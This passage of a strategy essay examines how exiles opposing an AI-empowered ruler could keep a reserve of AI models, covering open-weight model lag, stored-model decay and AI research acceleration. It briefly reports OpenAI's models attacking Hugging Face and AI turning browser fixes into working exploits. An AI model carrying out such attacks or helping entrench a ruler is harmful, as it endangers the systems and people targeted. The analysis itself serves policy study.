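The plan to return also gave the Nationalists a reason to avoid elections. They kept Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Legislators elected on the mainland in the late 1940s held their seats until 1991, because the Nationalists argued that new elections were impossible in constituencies under Communist control. A group that flees an entrenched ruler can entrench itself in its refuge. If an AI reserve answers only to the exiles' leaders, those leaders could likewise claim for decades that a vote must wait until the exiles can return.

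Taiwan became a democracy through pressure from its own people and from abroad, and through decisions by Chiang's son and the son's successor. Voters elected an entirely new legislature in 1992 and chose a president directly in 1996. By then few people expected to retake the mainland, and the government had formally ended its state of war with the Communists in 1991.

The chip industry grew just as slowly and drew on several sources. Sun Yun-suan, the electrical engineer, was economics minister in 1973 when he founded a public research institute for industry. The institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers there to train. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987 with the government's help, was born on the mainland but had left for Hong Kong and then America, where he worked for decades. Taiwan now makes most of the world's advanced chips, but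 the people who shipped gold out of Shanghai could not have planned for this. The reserve contributed a few capable people and a state that could invest, while much of the knowledge came later from the United States.

### What would carry over to AI exiles

Taiwan is good evidence that holdings can be out of a rival's reach when the rival takes power, and can stay out of reach afterward. But protecting them took a wide strait, 600,000 soldiers and an American fleet. Exiled researchers in Portugal would have no soldiers of their own and would depend on Portugal's police and allies.

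The case also supports the claim that a reserve can renew itself, though Taiwan's conditions were easier than those exiles opposing an American ruler would face. The Communists controlled almost nothing that Taiwan needed to buy. Its farmers grew rice, its power stations ran on local rivers and coal, and the United States sent the rest. The exiles would need chips from companies the ruler commands. Chips are also less flexible than gold, which could pay a soldier, buy wheat or back a banknote, and which did not become obsolete in storage. An opposition might therefore do well to keep a large part of its reserve as money in several countries and buy computing time as needed.

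Taiwan is the strongest evidence against the claim that the opposition will decide what the reserve does. The Nationalists lived on their own territory, raised their own taxes and commanded one of the largest armies in Asia, yet the United States could still forbid them to invade the mainland or build a nuclear bomb. The physicists who fled Germany had even less say over their work. An exile group that rents a building and imports its chips would probably be closer to the physicists' position than to the Nationalists'.

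The reserve was capable enough to hold Taiwan, because the sea made the island much easier to defend and American ships helped protect it. Retaking a country with more than fifty times Taiwan's population would have required the Nationalists to be much closer to parity with the Communists than they ever were, and the gap grew once China had nuclear weapons. The Communist government did not fall for any other reason either, so Chiang never got to use the treaties, archives and officials he had brought to govern China again.

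## How fast stored models fall behind

An opposition that stores an AI model falls further behind the longer it waits, just as the Nationalists on Taiwan fell further behind the mainland. Testers have measured how fast this happens, but the measurements are easy to misread because people use the word *lag* to mean different things.

A new open-weight model is usually some months behind the best closed models when it comes out, and this gap is its *lag at release*. If an opposition stores the model unchanged, the lag grows each day. The model keeps all its abilities in storage, so neither the lag at release nor the later lag measures how useful it is.

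Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives an example that separates lag in days from lag in points. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 3 December, 29 days later, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A stored model falls another day behind each day, but its gap in points grows only when someone releases a better model. By 3 December the best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337.

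The lag at release has varied a good deal, with no steady trend. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

### Why testers disagree about the lag

Measuring lag requires a scale that covers old and new models, and a rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The most commonly cited scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it.

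Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

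Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, published its own. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a mix of coding, web research and office tasks. The last row applies the stricter rule to Epoch AI's published scores.

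| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, mixed tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter rule | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

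The spread is partly due to the length of the tasks. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. The institute gives this result less weight than those from the short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also notes that open models were further behind on hacking in 2025, by six to ten months.

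The lag also depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of web page code that developers judge blind, so it had no lag on that task. But when models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. That is a serious weakness for exiles who want to search leaked archives. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model of October 2026, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI based that figure on a separate index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

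The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July also found a large gap in hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test's set of Chrome flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated network, the best American models got 11.5 steps further than K3 on average. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) warn that K3's overall hacking score is quite uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. A ruler who commands the developer could switch the safeguards off as well. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave that model's ExploitBench score as 100%, which made the gap on this test much wider even though K3's weights had not changed.

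Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Old benchmarks can also hide a gap because every good model scores near the top. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.2 scored 81% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. On the harder version 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6% and the best closed models scored about 34%. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

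Another measure is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to such data from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The length that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. At that doubling rate, two years after a frontier model was stored, the newest frontier models would handle tasks 2^(24/5.5), or about 21, times as long as the stored model could.

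Most of these estimates put a new open model four to seven months behind the public frontier, though K3.1 Pro was a recent exception at two months. Seven months is the safer assumption for an opposition planning to defend its network or search long documents.

### Models the public has not seen

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use, but a ruler who commands a developer can use its models before release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out. They suggest a shorter delay for Mythos. Even if its training had ended by mid-February 2026, only 114 days would have passed before the release of Fable 5.

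This delay adds to the lag. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1's abilities in house 114 days before releasing them, K3.1 Pro's full lag was 207 days. A delay as long as GPT-4's would make the lag 311 days, or about ten months. The true figure could be higher, because developers keep some models to themselves.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it seems to be much shorter in China. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) guesses that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, while American companies take months. It also considers it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models in house. A Chinese ruler might therefore have a smaller private lead over published Chinese models than an American ruler would have over published American ones. But Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to run safety tests,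 so this difference may not last. An escrow could avoid release delays if developers deposited each model when training ended instead of when they launched it.

### A model frozen at 174

Suppose an escrow holds a model that scores 174 on Epoch AI's index, the level of the public frontier in November 2026. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its comparison of open and closed models implies a faster pace of 24 points a year, if eight points equal four months.

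| Time in storage | Frontier at 14 points a year | Gap | Frontier at 24 points a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 181 | 7 | 186 | 12 |
| 1 year | 188 | 14 | 198 | 24 |
| 2 years | 202 | 28 | 222 | 48 |
| 5 years | 244 | 70 | 294 | 120 |

The frontier moved at about the faster pace in the latest year, rising from 150.3 in early November 2025 to 174 a year later. If the count starts two weeks later, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the rise is 21 points. However, the four-month figure behind the faster pace depends on the lenient rule for catching up. Under the stricter rule, eight points equal six months, which gives only 16 points a year. The score of 174 was also at the very top of the range that Epoch's trend predicted for that week. One year is too short to establish a new trend, and the five-year row extrapolates far from about two years of data.

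The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, which is 48 points below Fable 5.2. At the faster pace, a model stored now would be that far behind by the end of 2028. An open model with an average lag at release would start about eight points lower than the model in the table.

Models a few points apart on Epoch's index can differ greatly in how much work they can complete. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as an architectural drawing or a video. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of them in July 2026 and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, although Fable 5 is less than five points ahead on Epoch's index. The best result in October 2025 was 2.5%. Exiles who had stored that month's best model could complete one project in 40, while a government with Fable 5 could complete about one in six.

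### What can improve a stored model

Some of a stored model's skills stay useful even in a contest. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Exiles could use an old model to look for those weaknesses in their own network. They could also make the model cheaper to run or get better results from it.

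Better chips make a stored model cheaper to run but don't improve its answers. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for output of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Someone running the same stored model throughout would miss most of that saving, because the comparison switches to newer, smaller models as they reach GPT-4's level. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. An opposition that keeps collecting new open models therefore saves far more than one that relies on a single old model. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level.

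The exiles could let the model work longer on each question. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex with the usual token limit succeeded at half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. The paper also reports that the frontier has doubled the length of such tasks every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain equals about ten months of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because rerunning only the failures gave the model a second chance at them. Ten million tokens cost less than $5 at the advertised price that UK AISI used for GLM-5.2. But more computation does not always help. GLM-5.2 stalled in the simulated network even though it could use up to 100 million tokens.

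Better tools might also make up for some of a stored model's lag. A model that writes software works inside a program, often called a *harness*, that lets it open files, run tests and keep track of what it has done. In late 2025 GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used, but they say that Opus was better to work with because Anthropic had built a better harness for it. GPT-5.2 leads by 3.3 points on Epoch's index, or about three months of progress at 14 points a year. A good harness may therefore make up for around three months, though this estimate rests on thin evidence, a single case and a judgement about user experience. Exiles might also lack access to a good harness. Z.ai ran several of its tests of GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which exiles opposing an American ruler might not be able to use.

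Further training can achieve more. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from additional training. By August, about two months after GLM-5.2's release, the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, had risen from 46.2 to 66.9, which made up 78% of the gap to the best closed model in the comparison, at 72.7. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, which made up 56% of the gap to the best closed model, at 78. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a similar improvement to DeepSeek's V4 Flash. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro gained six points on Epoch's index between its April and August versions. If further training accounts for all of that gain, it was worth three to five months of frontier progress.

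Z.ai and DeepSeek achieved this with experienced staff and many chips. Interconnects reports that Z.ai credits more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute, and argues that a company can't get these just by copying a stronger model's answers. A few exiles with one server could train a model on their own documents, but they could hardly repeat Z.ai's work. The gain also doesn't last. In September, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench reopened the gap that GLM-5.3 had narrowed in August.

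Adding these gains together and subtracting them from the lag would overstate the exiles' progress, because the gains overlap and the ruler's developers use all of these methods on newer models, with more chips. The published scores of closed models already include extensive training and good harnesses. In a contest with the government, such improvements mostly keep the exiles from falling behind even faster. They help more with tasks that need only a fixed level of capability, since a model that narrowly failed at a task might now succeed.

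### After six months, two years and five years

With models six months behind the frontier, an opposition can do almost all its ordinary work, including translation, research, programming and answering questions from people at home. It can also handle much of its own defence. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face fended them off with the help of open-weight models, though it took real effort. A defender does not always need the attacker's model, but one company's success is limited evidence.

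A model this far behind can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Exiles with such a model would have to install updates very quickly, because criminals and small governments would have it too. The exiles could not expect the model to break into systems that the ruler's newest models had already searched for flaws.

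A two-year-old model would lose most contests with a current one. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is nearly that old. It scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, 34 points below Fable 5.2. Exiles who had stored R1 could still use it to translate broadcasts, summarise reports and draft answers about pay or amnesty, provided someone checked the results. They could not rely on it to finish a long software project. It would also be a poor choice for spotting the government's forgeries, defending a network against government hackers or looking for hidden loyalties in the government's AI.

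What a stored model can do after five years depends mainly on how good it was when it went into storage. The tests that defined the frontier in GPT-4's time consisted of multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and programs of a single function. Someone who stored such a model would have a modest assistant in 2028. By contrast, Mozilla estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. In 2031 a copy could still write and test a program to pay pensions, or help a hospital move its records off the fallen government's system. Its users would first have to supply five years of new laws and software manuals, and it might not be able to maintain systems designed by much newer AI.

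## Whether a compounding lead can still be contested

Those five-year estimates assume that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. If the ruler's AI helps build better AI, or runs factories that build more factories, his lead could grow faster every year. Whether anyone could still challenge him would depend on the form of that growth.

### The same lag and a wider gap

Suppose the ruler's economy is twice the size of the one that supports the exiles. If both grow by 10% a year, his will still be twice as large in a century. This is *exponential growth*, in which an economy grows by the same percentage every year. The ratio between two such economies changes only if their growth rates differ, and even then slowly. If the ruler's economy grew by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the ratio would take about nine years to rise from 2 to 3.

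In *hyperbolic growth* the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Tom Davidson, who also worked on the 2025 report about AI-enabled coups, uses a simple formula for it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so with k = 0.1, an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 10% a year, and one of size 0.5 at 5%.

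| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

The smaller economy grows faster every year but still falls further behind in size. It stays ten years behind the larger one, reaching size 1 in year 10 and size 2 in year 15. A lag measured in time, like the four to seven months for open models, can therefore look stable while the gap becomes enormous.

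In year 10 the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only until energy, materials or new discoveries run short. It also leaves out trade, copying, sabotage and war. It treats everything a country produces as a single number, even though exiles with rich hosts might still be unable to buy chips.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

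Davidson expects hyperbolic growth because AI that could do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into labour. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With such AI it could build workers, whose output would pay for more. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Output would have to double every couple of years before one country could leave the rest behind. The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent, since it let industrialising countries pull away from the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI could have a similar effect.

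The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. AI might raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%, which is roughly right if American output goes from one-third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

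No country is self-sufficient either, least of all in chips. Forethought gives the example of a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its economy later doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. Davidson therefore finds this objection unconvincing. But his example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. An American ruler who lost access to Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips might suffer more than the Dutch and the Koreans, at least in AI.

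He takes diffusion much more seriously. A leader has to discover new techniques, while followers can copy them, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a graph showing that the model did better when it computed for longer. The graph alone made similar systems easier to build. Foreign engineers can also take apart a robot, and foreign developers can distil any model they can pay to use.

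Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies might earn the most by selling guidance that helps German workers build better robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, and to prevent this Washington would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson doubts that an ordinary democracy would do that, but this is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

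However, he names a small group that has staged a coup as one of the few actors that might. With obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, the group could stop the trades that spread technology. So the objection that most weakens his argument in general applies least to an entrenched ruler.

The last objection is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away. A ruler who had already ended elections would have little trouble stopping a breakaway.

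### A lead of a few months

Some readers thought Davidson was too cautious. One argued that a six-month lead could be enough even for a country as small as Israel, if its AI did research a hundred times faster than people. Six months would then produce 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers abroad might need months to understand a captured robot, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also be harder, because no human employee would know the important secrets.

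Davidson answered that the followers would also have good AI, so copying would speed up along with invention, and that copiers start with more clues than inventors do. He also expects the acceleration in AI software to fade eventually. Other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots still took years, these countries would have time to catch up, because they would own most of the world's machinery.

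On this view, the leader has to gain more than half of the world's useful machinery before its advantage in software disappears. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machinery, so a single company that starts with $1 trillion and has nine months would have to double its machinery every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson originally estimated that machinery would double about once a year just after AI became able to do people's work. After the exchange, he considered much faster doubling more plausible than he had before, though he would still bet against one company managing it.

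The dispute therefore turns on how fast AI can improve its own software and how long that can go on.

### Measuring the acceleration

Software can improve much faster than factories can multiply, because a developer can use a better training method on the chips it already has. In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, better software alone would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

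AI R&D is not yet fully automated, but by late 2026 researchers could measure partial automation. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

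Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. An opposition that judged the ruler's progress by his public products could underestimate it in the same way.

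Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve partly because developers use more compute to train them. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra suggests that the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

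Other methods give lower numbers. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code makes them √8, or 2.83, times as productive. With a formula that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, Kwa gets an overall speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. AI may write longer or less useful code than people did, so the true figures could be smaller. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, engineers and researchers typically estimated that AI raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times.

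Estimates have risen quickly. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. By November, fourfold was the low end of Cotra's range. The evidence is still patchy, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and some of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. But several separate estimates would have to be far off for there to be no acceleration at all.

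People still do an important part of the work. Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 to be well below its own researchers and engineers. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully.

### What could slow it down

If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Jones models this kind of bottleneck in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, the effect of AI depends on how many tasks it does, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

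Kwa has some evidence that work other than coding doesn't completely bottleneck AI research. The amount of code researchers produced rose eightfold. If they had needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half their time, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their output of code. They must have found uses for the extra code, though some of those uses may not have been worth much.

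Compute for experiments may be a tighter limit. A researcher with ten times as many ideas needs more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they speed up. After allowing for that, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

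If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration compounds more slowly because it also needs more chips. That makes it easier for anyone to keep up with a ruler, but the need for chips puts exiles at a particular disadvantage, since they can copy ideas but not a hundred thousand chips.

### Could the reserve accelerate too?

Exiles with a good open model can also use it for AI research, and it may help each of them about as much as a similar model helps a researcher in the ruler's laboratories. But they would struggle to use it on the same scale. By August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's research staff by AI use were each using more than $7,000 worth a day at public prices. Ten exiles using that much would need over $25 million a year, before paying for any experiments.

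Kwa's weights give a rough estimate of the exiles' handicap. The estimate assumes that the ruler uses one cluster the size of Colossus 2, with 550,000 chips, and that the exiles' chips are just as good. The third column of the table assumes that people do the research and that the exiles have as many researchers as the ruler, which is far too generous to the exiles. The last column assumes that AI does the research. AI researchers also run on chips, so having fewer chips reduces the exiles' research labour and their experiments in the same proportion.

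| Exiles' chips | Share of the ruler's compute | Research pace with equal staff | Research pace if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 6% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 46% | 18% |

With 1,000 chips, a fully automated team of exiles would need more than 500 years to do what the ruler's team does in one year. The exiles could reach 18% of the speed of the ruler's team only if they had a site like one of Europe's planned gigafactories to themselves.

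The table counts only original research. Exiles would do better to spend their compute repeating what others have already shown to work and adapting models to their own tasks. How well they can do this depends on how much of others' work reaches them.

### What copying is worth

The gap between the ruler's best model and the exiles' best model equals the pace of progress multiplied by the lag, so acceleration and secrecy together widen it much more than either does alone. At 24 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a lag of four months is a gap of 8 points. If the ruler's pace doubled and copying still took four months, the gap would be 16 points. If he also stretched the lag to two years, it would be 96 points, twice the distance between the original GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

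Companies have already begun to restrict the spread of their knowledge, for reasons unrelated to entrenchment. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes safeguards on using the model to develop frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's reason, concern about accelerating AI development as a whole. That may well be a responsible policy, but a ruler who took over the company would already have the tools to withhold its knowledge.

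He would have more trouble controlling knowledge from abroad. Chinese developers do original research, and an American ruler couldn't order them to stop publishing, although he could make it harder for them to buy chips. Foreign engineers would also keep the knowledge they already had. A complete block on copying is therefore unlikely in the first year or two. It becomes easier later if foreign developers fall so far behind that they have little worth publishing and the ruler's own AI makes discoveries that no one outside his laboratories has seen.

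### Three ways it could go

How long a reserve stays useful depends on which of three courses AI progress takes. This table assumes that the exiles keep their chips running and replace them when they can.

| Course of progress | Tasks that need parity | Tasks with a fixed threshold | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, and techniques spread | Close behind for as long as new models arrive | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
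| Short acceleration that levels off | Much further behind for about 18 months | Indefinitely, if people at home can still act | Indefinitely |
| Long acceleration with copying blocked | Hopeless within months | For years abroad, perhaps only months at home | Perhaps a few years |

If progress is steady, exiles who keep collecting new open models stay four to seven months behind. Apart from their shrinking share of the world's compute, they are no worse off in the tenth year than in the first, and they can do more of the fixed-threshold tasks each year.

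A short acceleration is harder to judge. Suppose the ruler's developers fit three years of progress into one and then return to their old pace, while the exiles stay six months behind throughout. At first the gap equals half a year of ordinary progress. It grows to a year and a half within six months, stays there until the burst ends, and returns to half a year six months later. If the exiles had enough chips to run the newer models, their position relative to the ruler would then be roughly what it was before the burst.

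In the meantime, though, the ruler would have had a much larger advantage for about 18 months, and he could use it to make changes that outlast it. Forethought similarly argues that a country's temporary economic lead would disappear once growth reached its limits, unless the country had already used it to take unclaimed resources, such as solar energy in space. More modestly, a ruler could use the 18 months to replace his soldiers with robots. The exiles' renewed access to good models would then come too late to help anyone persuade a garrison to refuse orders. The exiles would still have the means to rebuild, but they might wait much longer for a chance to use them.

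Suppose that in the long acceleration, the ruler's AI improves at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. It would make 14 years of ordinary progress in three years. Fourteen years before Fable 5.2, one of the most impressive achievements in AI was a program that could name the objects in photographs. Exiles who received nothing new could not defend a network against an opponent that far ahead, or find anything he had hidden in his models.

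The exiles' old model could still translate leaflets, and a newspaper in exile could keep using it for years. But getting a leaflet to readers at home means competing with the ruler's censors, who would soon win. Tasks that need only a fixed level of capability would become useless inside the country one by one, because each depends at some point on a channel the ruler can close.

A compounding lead would also make rebuilding harder. If the ruler fell after three years of it, his successors would inherit power stations and hospitals that much better AI had redesigned, and the reserve's three-year-old model might be unable to help run them. They could use the ruler's AI if they trusted it. Otherwise the old model might help people return to simpler systems, if the country had kept the manuals and some of the equipment. The ruler is also least likely to fall in this case, since no foreign power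 could match him and he would need few people at home.

Progress appears to have accelerated in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but nobody knows whether it will compound for that long. However, the lag of open models at release had not clearly grown by December, so either techniques were still spreading or followers were still finding their own.

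Exiles would need to know which course AI progress was taking, because a long acceleration would leave them only months to attempt anything that requires parity. Developers could provide some of the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their compute. A ruler would probably stop such reports, but exiles could treat that as a warning.

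A compounding lead also favours only the country that is ahead. If the ruler's country trailed the frontier in AI, as China did in late 2026, a long acceleration elsewhere would leave him behind as well. The exiles' hosts might then have the advantage he had hoped for, and his best defence would be to copy from them.
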